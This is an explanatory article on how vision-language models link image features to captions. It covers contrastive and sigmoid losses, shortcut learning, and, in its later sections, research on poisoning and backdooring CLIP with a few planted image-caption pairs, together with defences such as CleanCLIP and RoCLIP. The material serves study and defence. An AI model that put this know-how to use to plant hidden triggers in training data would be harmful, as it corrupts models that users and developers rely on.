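# How vision-language models bind images to text, and how training can bind them to the wrong features

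## What it means to bind an image to text

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes images and text as input and returns a score, a label or more text. People use these models to caption photographs, search image collections with a written query, and answer questions about charts, documents and medical scans. All of these uses depend on links between what is in an image and what is in a text. The model learns these links from examples, and researchers often call this process *binding*.

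A photograph of a red cube beside a blue sphere might have the caption "a red cube and a blue sphere" and a small white star in the bottom corner, perhaps a photo agency's logo. A person reading the caption knows that it describes the two objects, not the star, but a model at the start of training doesn't. Training on many captioned pictures strengthens whatever features of the pictures help predict the captions. If the star appears on every picture of a red cube and on no others, it predicts the words "red cube" as well as the cube does. The star is also easier to detect, because it always has the same shape, size and position.

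### From pixels and words to vectors

Neural networks compute with numbers, so the photograph and the caption must first become lists of numbers. The component that converts them is called an *encoder*, and each list it produces is called an *embedding*. An embedding can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training moves the points for inputs with similar content close together.

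*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on these models, describes a typical image encoder. The encoder cuts the image into square patches, lists the pixel values of each patch, and multiplies each list by a learned matrix to get a vector. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into 14-pixel squares, gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches and so 256 vectors, called *image tokens*. Further layers mix information between the tokens, so the token for a patch inside the cube comes to reflect the rest of the cube and some of the scene around it. Many encoders also pass an extra token through these layers to summarize the whole image. For text, a tokenizer similarly splits the caption into words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each piece gets its own vector.

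To compare two embeddings, most models use *cosine similarity*, which measures the angle between them and ignores their length:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. In two dimensions, an image embedding (3, 4) and a caption embedding (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Doubling either vector doesn't change the similarity.

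The mixing of information between tokens happens through *attention*. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, use a stripped-down version that shows the idea. A query vector $q$ gets a dot product with every token $s_i$. Exponentiating these scores and dividing by their sum turns them into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted mean of the tokens:

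$$a_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot s_j}},\qquad \bar{s}=\sum_i a_i s_i$$

With three tokens that score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79 percent of the weight and the others a little under 11 percent each. Real models also multiply the tokens by learned matrices first, and run many such operations in parallel and in successive layers. The weights in each operation still sum to one, so more weight on the patch with the star leaves less for the patches with the cube.

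### Two designs

The older of the two designs keeps image and text apart until the last step. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced its best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each ending in a learned projection into the same space. The photograph becomes one vector and the caption another, and their cosine similarity is the model's score for the pair. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet with a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for scoring true pairs above mismatched ones. CLIP and similar models are therefore called *contrastive models*.

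A trained contrastive model can sort images into categories it wasn't trained to sort. One writes a short description of each category, embeds the descriptions and picks the one closest to the image's embedding. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the model was given no training examples of the task itself. The design has a bottleneck, however, because the image encoder has no access to the caption and must fit everything about the image that might matter for any caption into a single vector.

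A *generative vision-language model* removes that bottleneck by passing the image tokens to a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early version called LLaVA. It takes the grid of patch features $Z$ from CLIP's image encoder and multiplies them by a learned matrix $W$ to get vectors $H = WZ$ of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model processes these vectors as tokens, together with the words of the question, and writes its answer one token at a time. It is trained with an autoregressive loss, which rewards a high probability for each correct next token. Other models connect the image encoder and language model in more complex ways, such as with extra attention layers, but follow the same outline.

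Attention lets the model put weight on the patches where the cube is while it writes the word "red", and then on other patches for the next word. But the answer can still fail to reflect the image, for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues never updated CLIP's encoder while they trained LLaVA, so any detail that the encoder discards cannot reach the language model. Second, a language model has a *language prior*, meaning that it can guess a lot from the question alone. It will probably answer "yellow" when asked for the colour of a banana, with or without a photograph.

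### Two meanings of "binding"

Researchers use the word "binding" for two different things, and sometimes use the same phrase, "cross-modal binding", for both. In *To See is Not to Learn*, by Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), it means the associations in generative models that tie visual and textual evidence to the answer. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, by Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), it means the ability of a model like CLIP to tell which colour goes with which shape by comparing an image embedding with text embeddings.

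Separate names help distinguish two senses of "binding". *Cross-modal binding* is best reserved for the learned link through which an image feature changes which text the model matches or writes. *Attribute-object binding* means matching each attribute to the object it belongs to.

Either can fail without the other. A model may correctly link red pixels to the word "red" and cube-like edges to the word "cube", yet still accept the caption "a blue cube and a red sphere" for the example photograph. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for multimodal models, calls this mistake attribute swapping. Conversely, a model may pair the colours and shapes correctly but also link the caption to the star in the corner. It will pass a test on swapped colours but make a mistake when the star appears on a picture of a dog.

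Huang and colleagues give attribute-object binding an exact definition. They describe a scene by two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code records which features are present, and the object code records which objects are present. With two colours and two shapes, the codes for the example and for its swapped twin look like this:

| Scene | Feature code (red, blue, cube, sphere) | Object code (red cube, red sphere, blue cube, blue sphere) |
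|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue cube, red sphere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The object code determines the feature code, but not vice versa. Binding information is the amount by which an embedding $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the object code $O$, or $I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$. If the two scenes in the table are equally likely and no others can occur, that uncertainty is one bit, and an embedding that records only the features does not reduce it.

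To measure this quantity in real encoders, Huang and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a frozen embedding as input and predict what it contains. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, computes a weighted sum. They tested DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, using images that showed 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes. The best probe on the summary token recovered 48.5 percent of the binding information, compared with 92.2 percent for a probe with access to all the patch tokens. This difference is relevant to the choice between the two designs because contrastive training usually works on a summary vector, while generative models use the full set of patches. However, a probe shows only that the information can be decoded and does not show that the model uses it.

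The idea of a binding problem comes from the study of human vision. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that people first register simple features, such as colour and orientation, automatically and across the whole visual field at once. People then combine these features into objects by focusing attention on one location after another. In one experiment, six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, on cards with up to 30 letters. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, and a little less than half as steeply on cards with the target as on cards without it. Treisman and Gelade inferred that people checked the letters one by one, at about 60 milliseconds each, and stopped when they found the target. On cards with the target, they would check about half the letters on average, so each additional letter should add roughly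 30 milliseconds. When the target had a feature that no other letter shared, because it was blue or an S, each additional letter on these cards added only about 3 milliseconds. The theory also predicts that without focused attention, people can combine features wrongly, so that someone shown a red circle and a blue square reports a blue circle. Treisman called such errors *illusory conjunctions*. How the brain usually avoids them is still largely an open problem.

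Attention in Treisman's sense is a person's focus on one place, while attention in a transformer is a weighted mean that takes in all patches at once. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) gives this difference as the reason to expect illusory conjunctions in models too, because they have no explicit step that selects a location. They may have an implicit one, however. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that generative models keep objects apart with a kind of internal index based on position, and they traced binding errors to failures of that index.

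*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) attributes this problem to a trade-off in how a network can encode objects. A conjunctive code has a separate entry for every combination of features, so eight colours and eight shapes need 64 entries, and a red cube never interferes with a red sphere. A compositional code needs only 16 entries, one per feature, and extends naturally to combinations that never occurred in training, but both red objects then use the same entry for "red". *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) tested this account on a generative model, Qwen2.5-VL, with a search task much like Treisman's. When the target was a green T, the model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with it, such as a green L or a red T, which is what interference between shared codes would produce.

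### Shortcuts and planted features

A separate issue in cross-modal binding is the *spurious association*, a learned link between a feature and a text that holds in the training data but is not part of what the text means. The link from the star in the corner to "red cube" is a clear example.

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, define a *shortcut* as a feature that is easy to learn and lowers the training loss but may not be enough for the task one cares about. A shortcut need not be spurious. If the cube is the only red thing in a collection of pictures, a model can find its caption from redness alone. The caption does mention red, so the link is correct, but a model that learns only this link has learned nothing about cubes.

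A *planted perturbation* is a mark, noise pattern or piece of text that someone deliberately adds to training data and that a model may learn as a shortcut. An attacker might plant one as a *trigger* that changes the model's output when it appears in a later input. Data owners might plant one to protect their data from unauthorized training. Zhao and colleagues add faint noise to images and a short phrase to the accompanying text, so that a model trained on the data without permission fits the noise. Such samples are called *unlearnable examples* because a model fits them easily but learns little from them that helps on clean data.

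Researchers also plant features to find out what training does, because the effects of a planted feature are easier to isolate than those of a feature in ordinary photographs. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model recognises cubes by the wooden table they usually stand on. Some captions mention the table, so the link is partly legitimate. Editing the table out also changes the shadows and the edges of the cube. And nobody has labelled the content that each image shares with its caption, so, as Bleeker and colleagues point out, it is impossible to measure directly how much of that content a model has captured.

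Planting a feature in the data avoids these problems. Bleeker and colleagues laid images of handwritten digits over each photograph and appended the same digits to its caption, so that the caption of a baseball picture ended in "1 0 1 9 9 2". The experimenters know that the digits are unrelated to what the picture shows. They also know which samples contain them and can leave them out at test time. The original picture and caption are still there, so a model that learned everything useful should do no worse on clean test data than one that never saw a digit. If it matches pairs well when the digits are present and badly when they are absent, it has been relying on them.

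Bleeker and colleagues also trained models with digits on only the images or only the captions, to test whether the digits do harm just by covering part of the picture or cluttering the caption. The digits add the same clutter to that side of the pair, but they can't help match images to captions. A drop in performance that appears only with digits on both sides must therefore come from the shortcut.

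A different number for every pair is a far more reliable cue than most things in ordinary photographs, so we could not infer from a large effect how often ordinary data cause the same problem. Bleeker and colleagues also varied the strength of the cue by drawing the numbers at random from a range of roughly $2^n$ values. With $n = 0$, every pair carries the same number, which doesn't help the model tell pairs apart. With $n = 3$, there are about eight values, so in a batch of 64 pairs about eight share each number, and the model still needs the content of the pictures to tell those eight apart.

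## 2021: What contrastive training rewards

It matters how many pairs share a planted number, because a contrastive model learns by telling apart the pairs in one batch. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 pairs. Two encoders embed the pictures and captions in the batch, and the model computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption, which gives a square table of about a billion numbers. The entries on the diagonal belong to the true pairs. The loss treats all the others as mismatches, even where a caption also fits another pair's picture.

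For each row of the table, the model has to pick which caption came with a given picture, and for each column, which picture came with a given caption. Radford and colleagues trained the model to match whole captions because this is easier than predicting a caption's exact words, since people describe the same picture in many ways.

The model turns the similarities in a row into probabilities the same way it turns attention scores into weights, but first divides each similarity by a number $\tau$, the *temperature*. Without this step, even a perfect model could not get a low loss, because a true match with a similarity of 1 against 32,767 false ones at −1 would get a probability of about 0.02 percent. CLIP learns the temperature along with its other parameters, starting from 0.07 and never going below 0.01.

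If $s_{ik}$ is the similarity of picture $i$ with caption $k$, the loss for a batch of $N$ pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term covers the rows and the second covers the columns. Each is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, so researchers call the combination a symmetric cross-entropy or *InfoNCE* loss.

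### When one feature is enough

In a batch of two pairs with a temperature of 0.1, each true match might have a similarity of 0.3 early in training, and each false match 0.2. Dividing by the temperature gives 3 and 2, so the true match gets a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^2)=0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73=0.31$.

If each picture contains its own printed number and its caption ends in the same number, the encoders can learn to match the numbers. The similarity of the true match might then rise to 0.6 while that of the false match stays at 0.2, giving a probability of 0.98 and a loss of 0.02. The loss can fall this low even if the model has learned nothing about what the pictures show.

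The gradient determines how far each training step moves the model. If the true match has probability $p$, the gradient with respect to its similarity has size $(1-p)/\tau$. That is 2.7 without the numbers and 0.18 with them, about 15 times smaller. The model can only strengthen another feature, such as the shape of a cube, by changing these same similarities, so the training signal for that feature shrinks by the same factor. An easy feature can therefore keep a model from learning others by leaving too little error to correct.

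The strength of this effect in a real batch depends on the temperature. Suppose a batch has 32,767 false matches, each with a similarity of 0.2. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, raising the true match's similarity from 0.3 to 0.6 raises its probability from about 0.01 percent to 0.9 percent, and nearly all of the gradient remains. At the minimum temperature of 0.01, the same change raises the probability from 40 percent to nearly 100 percent, and the gradient nearly vanishes. The two-pair figures therefore probably describe the later stages of training better than the start.

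Repetition affects which features a model learns first. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman point out in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that similar pairs produce similar gradients, which add up, so the model quickly learns what the pairs have in common. By the same reasoning, the model should learn a star that appears on thousands of pictures with the same caption sooner than a detail that looks different each time.

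### The sigmoid loss and current encoders

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the multiple-choice questions with separate yes-or-no questions. Their model, SigLIP, asks of every picture and caption in the batch whether they belong together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ik}(t\,s_{ik}+b)}}$$

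Here $z_{ik}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. The learned factor $t$ replaces $1/\tau$, and the learned bias $b$ raises or lowers the predicted probability of a match for all pairs. Because almost all pairs in a batch are not matches, Zhai and colleagues started $b$ at −10. A pair with zero similarity then has a predicted probability of about 1 in 22,000 of being a match, which is close to the true rate in a large batch.

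The change was mostly for practical reasons. No term in the sigmoid loss needs a sum over the whole batch, which saves memory, and it did better than the older loss in batches below about 16,000 pairs. SigLIP performed best with batches of about 32,000. The older loss peaked at 98,000 and still did not surpass SigLIP.

The two losses treat shortcuts similarly in that both pull a true pair together less strongly as the model becomes confident about it. They differ when a feature raises every similarity by the same amount. Such a feature has no effect on CLIP's loss, which only compares candidates, but the sigmoid loss penalises it on every mismatched pair.

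SigLIP's successor, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), is now a common source of image encoders for generative models. It was trained on 40 billion examples with the same sigmoid loss, plus other tasks. A small text decoder learns to write captions and locate the objects they mention. In the last fifth of training, the encoder also learns to predict features of the full image from crops and from images with half the patches masked. These additions reward detail that a matching task might let the encoder ignore. The encoder of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL also appears to have had contrastive pretraining. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) mentions CLIP pretraining, and *Penguin-VL* (2026) reports that the encoder began as a SigLIP model.

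Some developers have dropped the separate stage. Moonshot trained Kimi K3's encoder from scratch together with the language model. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes frozen encoders for most model sizes, but the 12-billion-parameter version has no encoder and feeds image patches into the language model through a single matrix multiplication.

Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, tested whether a separate contrastive pretraining stage is useful. They trained every part of their models themselves, using the same data and total computation. An encoder trained from scratch with the language model did as well on visual questions as one with contrastive pretraining. More contrastive pretraining raised a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 80.4 to 84.4 percent, but the finished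 model answered questions no better. They pretrained their encoders only on images that the full models also trained on, so released encoders trained on more data may still have an advantage. Contrastive training is widespread in current models but looks optional, and its objective is only one of the things that shape them.

### The ideal score measures co-occurrence

We can also ask what score a model would give if it minimised the loss perfectly. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark paper, gives a short derivation. Suppose a model sees a picture $x$ and $N$ captions. One caption comes from those that people write for $x$, and the others come at random from the whole collection. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that caption $c_i$ is the true one is

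$$P(i\mid x)=\frac{p(c_i\mid x)/p(c_i)}{\sum_k p(c_k\mid x)/p(c_k)}$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so the exponentiated score must be proportional to $p(c\mid x)/p(c)$. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, state the result for CLIP's two-sided loss. The best score is

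$$g^*(x,c)=\ln\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}+\text{constant}$$

The fraction is how many times more often the picture and caption occur together than they would by chance. Its logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that yes-or-no losses have the same optimum, so this interpretation also applies to SigLIP.

Imagine 1,000 captioned pictures. Twenty captions contain the word "camel", and all twenty pictures, and no others, show a camel. Eighteen of the twenty also show sand, and 50 pictures show sand in all. By chance, 50 × 20/1,000 = 1 picture would combine sand with the word "camel". The real number is 18, so sand is 18 times likelier with "camel" than by chance. The same sum for the camel itself gives 50. Now let someone add a small star to the twenty camel pictures:

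| Feature of the picture | Pictures with it | Of these, captioned "camel" | Ratio to chance | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 50 | 18 | 18 | 2.9 |
| Camel | 20 | 20 | 50 | 3.9 |
| Planted star | 20 | 20 | 50 | 3.9 |

A model can lower the loss equally well by using the camel or the star. Sand is less reliable because 32 pictures show sand without a camel, but it is still a strong cue. It also covers much of the picture and looks similar each time, so a model may well learn it first.

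Rare features can score even higher. A number that appears only on one picture and in its caption occurs with that caption 1,000 times more often than by chance. The digits that Bleeker and colleagues planted come close to this when nearly every pair has a different number, which helps explain why they are such an effective shortcut.

The table ranks each feature separately, but the ideal score applies to whole pictures. In this example, a model that recognises camels perfectly gains nothing from sand, because the camel already determines whether the caption says "camel". It would give a picture of an empty desert a very low score for the word. A perfect minimiser of the loss would therefore ignore sand, and the ratio of 18 describes the reward for learning sand *before* camels. Whether a model that learns sand first later stops relying on it depends on how much error remains on the 32 other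 desert pictures and the two camels without sand. The star causes no such error, so even a perfect minimiser could still rely on it.

Real encoders don't reach the ideal. Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons: training may settle on a poor solution, and a product of two vectors of limited length can't represent every pattern of scores. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that successful training depends on pointwise mutual information at all. Pointwise mutual information is minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, which a bounded similarity cannot match, and closer estimates of mutual information don't seem to produce better embeddings. This seems a good reason not to treat CLIP's scores as measured co-occurrence, but the loss still rewards any feature of the picture that goes with the caption, whatever the caption means.

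### Why varied captions can make training more robust

Despite these shortcuts, Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's zero-shot classifiers coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images than classifiers trained on labels, even when both were equally accurate on familiar ones. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues propose a theory to explain this in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023).

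Their first mechanism comes from contrasting pictures of the same kind. Suppose both pictures in the two-pair batch show cows on grass. The grass raises each picture's similarity with both captions, from 0.3 to 0.6 for the true match and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the false one, so the probability of the true match stays at 0.73. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes the two cows, if the captions mention it. A classifier that learns from the label "cow" doesn't have to learn this difference.

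Xue and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which two numbers describe each picture. The core number, for the animal, averages +1 or −1 depending on the class but varies a lot. The spurious number, for the background, stays close to +1 or −1. Its sign matches the class in nearly all the training pictures but in only half of the test pictures. Under these conditions, a classifier trained on labels relies on the steadier background number and gets at most two thirds of the test pictures right.

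In this analysis, a contrastive model weights each feature by how strongly it varies together with the features in the text. With a variance of 1, the animal gets a weight of 1 + 1 = 2, and the background gets about 1. With these weights, the model reaches at least 81 percent accuracy, when no model could exceed 85 percent. The background still lowers accuracy to 69 percent on pictures where it conflicts with the class, but a model trained on labels classifies at most a third of these correctly.

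The extra weight on the animal comes entirely from captions that describe how individual animals differ. If every caption just said "cow", the animal's weight would fall to 1, the same as the background's, and accuracy on the conflicting pictures would drop to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Describing the background in more detail makes almost no difference.

The second mechanism works across classes. If most pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, a label-trained classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. Captions of wolves in front of bare trees can correct this for a contrastive model, but a classifier trained on the label "wolf" isn't trained to recognize the tree. Xue and colleagues prove that this correction can raise accuracy from below 60 percent to 100 percent, but their condition is demanding. With the feature strengths in their example, their formula requires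 about 3,600 classes, even if the captions mention every detail. With 8,000 classes, captions would need to mention each side detail at least 45 percent of the time.

Experiments partly support the theory. Xue and colleagues placed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where the colour matched the class in 99.5 percent of training images, and varied how specific the simulated captions were. Contrastive training beat label training only when the captions specified the digits well. On real photographs, models became less robust when plain labels replaced the captions and when the loss no longer contrasted pairs from the same class. These models were small, and most were shallow networks on top of pretrained encoders. Xue and colleagues also acknowledge that Fang and colleagues reached a contrary result in 2022, attributing CLIP's robustness to its diverse training images and finding that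 the loss and the text contributed little.

The theory also applies only to zero-shot use, because training a classifier on the embeddings brings back the weakness of label training. Its proofs assume linear encoders and a simplified loss in which the pull on a true pair doesn't weaken as the model becomes more confident. This leaves out the effect in the two-pair example, where learning an easy feature removed most of the gradient. The proofs show that contrasting similar pictures can favour the right feature, but they don't show whether a strong shortcut would stop the model from learning that feature.

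The kind of shortcut also matters. Grass and a fixed star look much the same in every picture, so they don't help distinguish two pictures that both contain them. A number that varies widely between pictures and always appears in the caption has the properties that give the cow its advantage over the grass, so in Xue and colleagues' analysis it would also get a large weight.

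## 2021 to 2025: A few planted pairs can tie a visual mark to a caption

A rare fixed mark can still help a model tell pictures apart. If only one picture in ten thousand carries the mark, a batch of about a thousand seldom contains two such pictures, so the mark usually distinguishes its picture from the rest of the batch. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured how few such pictures a model needs to learn the mark.

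They trained an open-source version of CLIP from scratch on Conceptual Captions, 3 million captioned images from the web, and ran two kinds of experiment. In *targeted poisoning*, the planted examples pair one picture with captions about something else, to test whether the model later puts that picture in the wrong class. In a *backdoor* experiment, many different pictures carry the same small patch and have captions about one chosen class, to test whether adding the patch to new pictures makes the model put them in that class. The backdoor experiment more closely resembles the star in the corner.

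### Three pairs in three million

For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis picked a picture and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random. If the class was "basketball", for example, they paired the picture with captions about basketball, added these pairs to the training data and trained the model as usual. With three planted pairs, zero-shot classification put the picture in the chosen class 40 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. With 15 planted pairs in a collection of 15 million images, the attack succeeded 20 percent of the time.

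In the backdoor experiment, the patch covered about half a percent of each picture. When 300 pictures, or 0.01 percent of the data, carried the patch, the backdoor worked 50 percent of the time. The models classified ordinary pictures about as accurately as models trained without planted data, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the link.

The small patch made the embeddings of unrelated pictures similar. Two ordinary pictures typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, while two pictures with the patch averaged 0.78, five standard deviations higher.

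Later experiments had higher success rates. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) reported 95 percent with 75 marked pictures. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reported 100 percent with the patch on 0.01 percent of pictures. Both teams planted captions like "a photo of a banana", which resemble the descriptions used in zero-shot classification, while Carlini and Terzis took their backdoor captions from the training data. This probably explains part of the difference, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

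### Does the image move, or the text?

Training can fit a false pair, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "basketball game", by moving the picture's embedding towards the caption's, moving the caption's embedding towards the picture's, or moving both part of the way. All three lower the loss equally well, but if only the caption's embedding moves, the image encoder still represents the picture as a dog.

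Carlini and Terzis's main insight was that when one image is paired with varied captions, training tends to move the image's embedding rather than the captions'. Suppose fifty different basketball captions accompany the same picture. To fit these pairs through the text encoder, the model would have to shift fifty embeddings, while true pairs elsewhere in the data hold many similar captions in place. Moving the picture's single embedding is simpler. The same reasoning applies to a patch, because a single change in how the image encoder responds to it fits all the marked pairs.

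In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) tested where the link ends up by swapping encoders between a clean model and one with a planted patch. The task had ten classes, so one would expect a success rate of about 10 percent without any link.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | Success rate of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 9.9% |
| Clean | Planted | 9.9% |
| Planted | Clean | 99.99% |
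| Planted | Planted | 100% |

The link was therefore almost entirely in the image encoder. But these models started from OpenAI's trained weights, so the text encoder had already learned how to represent captions. Training from scratch might divide the change between the two encoders differently.

Different kinds of marks affect different parts of the image encoder. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, split image embeddings into the contributions of different parts of the network. They found that small patches mainly affected the attention operations, especially in the last layer, while faint patterns spread over the whole picture mainly affected the layers that process each token separately.

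Carlini and Terzis found that the patch sometimes changed zero-shot classification but not the output of a linear probe trained on the same image embeddings. In targeted poisoning, either both changed or neither did. They left the difference unexplained, but the two classifiers use the embeddings differently. Zero-shot classification relies on the comparison of picture and caption that the planted pairs trained, while this probe learned its boundaries from 50,000 labelled pictures without the patch. The embedding of a patched picture could be close to that of the caption "basketball" but so far from those of real basketball pictures that the probe wouldn't classify it as basketball. If so, the image encoder carries the link, but the link depends partly on where the picture's embedding lies relative to the text's.

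This separation does not always hold. Xiang and colleagues also found success rates near 100 percent for classifiers trained on frozen image embeddings. But the same models showed almost no effect in image-text retrieval, so a planted link that strongly affects one use of an encoder may have little effect on another.

### Why a model learns isolated pairs at all

A few hundred planted pairs can have an effect among 3 million, although Yang and colleagues observed that they start at a disadvantage because the combined gradients of similar clean pairs don't help them. If a picture of a deer has a caption about trucks, the gradients from other deer pictures and other truck captions point elsewhere, so the picture's similarity to its caption rises more slowly.

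The model catches up on the planted pairs later because the gradient on a clean pair shrinks as the model fits it. A planted pair with a match probability near zero then has a gradient about 50 times as large as that of a clean pair with a probability of 0.98. The ratio is smaller in real training, where many clean pairs never reach such a high probability, but the planted pair's gradient is still larger. No clean picture contains the patch, so no clean pair counteracts the link. The marked pictures also resemble each other, so their gradients add up.

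CLIP often learns planted pairs late in training, but not always. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method designed for ordinary image classifiers, finds planted samples by looking for an unusually low loss early in training. When Huang and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a patched pair had a lower loss than a clean pair only 28 percent of the time, as one would expect if the model learns patched pairs late. But results for other planted patterns were closer to chance, and Bansal and colleagues caught 65 percent of 1,500 patched pictures with a version of the same method.

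The number of planted pairs seems to matter more than their share of the data. Carlini and Terzis kept 300 marked pictures and varied the size of the whole collection from 50,000 to 3 million, and the strength of the link barely changed. With 75 marked pictures, the link weakened only when the collection grew beyond a million. Adding clean data therefore doesn't reliably weaken a planted link, at least in this range.

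The number of planted examples also affects what the model learns about the mark. With 75 examples, the model learned a patch that always appeared in the same corner, but not one placed at random. With several hundred, it also learned the randomly placed patch and responded to it anywhere in a picture.

Larger models learned the link more reliably. A model with 1 million parameters never learned it, models with 5 million sometimes did, and models with 30 million always did. Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to test larger ones. Extensive earlier training on clean data gave little protection. Bansal and colleagues later took OpenAI's released CLIP, which had trained on 400 million pairs, and trained it further on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of which had a patch. The patch then worked 94.6 percent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 59.6 to 58.4 percent.

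Planted pairs can also work when their captions are true. Bansal and colleagues put the mark only on pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas, without changing the captions. This is almost the same as the case of the star on pictures of red cubes. The model could have lowered its loss by recognising bananas, but it also learned the mark. When the researchers added the mark to other pictures, the model classified 84 percent of them as bananas. The strength of the shortcut depends heavily on the encoder. In a similar experiment, Huang and colleagues got 95 percent with a convolutional image encoder but only 19 percent with a transformer encoder, the patch-based kind common in current models.

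### Weakening the link

Further training on clean pairs might seem an obvious remedy. Bansal and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned to link a patch to bananas. They used 100,000 clean pairs and compared several kinds of training:

| Further training | Patched pictures classified as "banana" | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| Usual contrastive loss | 99.8% | 18.5% |
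| Separate losses for images and texts | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 18.1% |

Training on clean pictures with the usual loss left the link between the patch and "banana" intact. Those pictures don't contain the patch, so their loss is the same whether or not the model has learned the link, and nothing directly pushes the model to unlearn it.

CleanCLIP adds a separate loss for each encoder. One trains the image encoder to give a picture and an altered copy similar embeddings, and to give different pictures dissimilar ones. The other does the same for captions in the text encoder. These losses almost removed the link between the planted mark and its caption, but used alone they also damaged the match between pictures and captions. Combining them with the usual loss preserved most of the accuracy.

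Bansal and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each picture and a copy that carried a faint overlay instead of a patch. It was 0.8 in a model that had never trained on the overlay and 0.19 in the model with the planted link. CleanCLIP raised it back to about 0.7, which means the image encoder had again begun to represent what the picture showed.

They attribute this to each encoder learning independently of the other, which breaks the association between mark and caption. Since the clean pictures contain no mark, the effect must be indirect. Perhaps training an encoder to recognise a picture under many alterations stops one small feature from determining the whole embedding, though the experiments don't establish this mechanism.

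The method needs a fair amount of clean data, since the patch still worked half the time when 50,000 clean pairs were used instead of 100,000. It also works much better after training on planted pairs than during it. When Bansal and colleagues used the same combined loss from the start, on data with planted pairs, it failed against three of four kinds of mark. Yang and colleagues likewise found that using it from the start left a patch's success rate unchanged at 49 percent. During such training, the planted pairs keep rebuilding the link that the separate losses weaken. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) reports that earlier cleaning methods also fail on simple structured marks, and proposes a different method of further training that works even with synthetic pairs.

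Training on labelled photographs was more effective. When Bansal and colleagues trained the image encoder on 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures, the success rate fell to zero or nearly zero for all four kinds of mark. But this method requires labels for the intended task and reduces some of the generality that makes CLIP useful.

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the link from forming. Their method, RoCLIP, keeps a changing pool of captions from the training data. Every third pass through the data, it matches each picture with the most similar caption in the pool instead of the picture's own caption. A clean picture of a deer will probably get another caption about deer. A deer picture with a planted caption about trucks will probably get one about deer too, because planted pairs are learned slowly and, early in training, the picture's embedding has not yet moved towards trucks.

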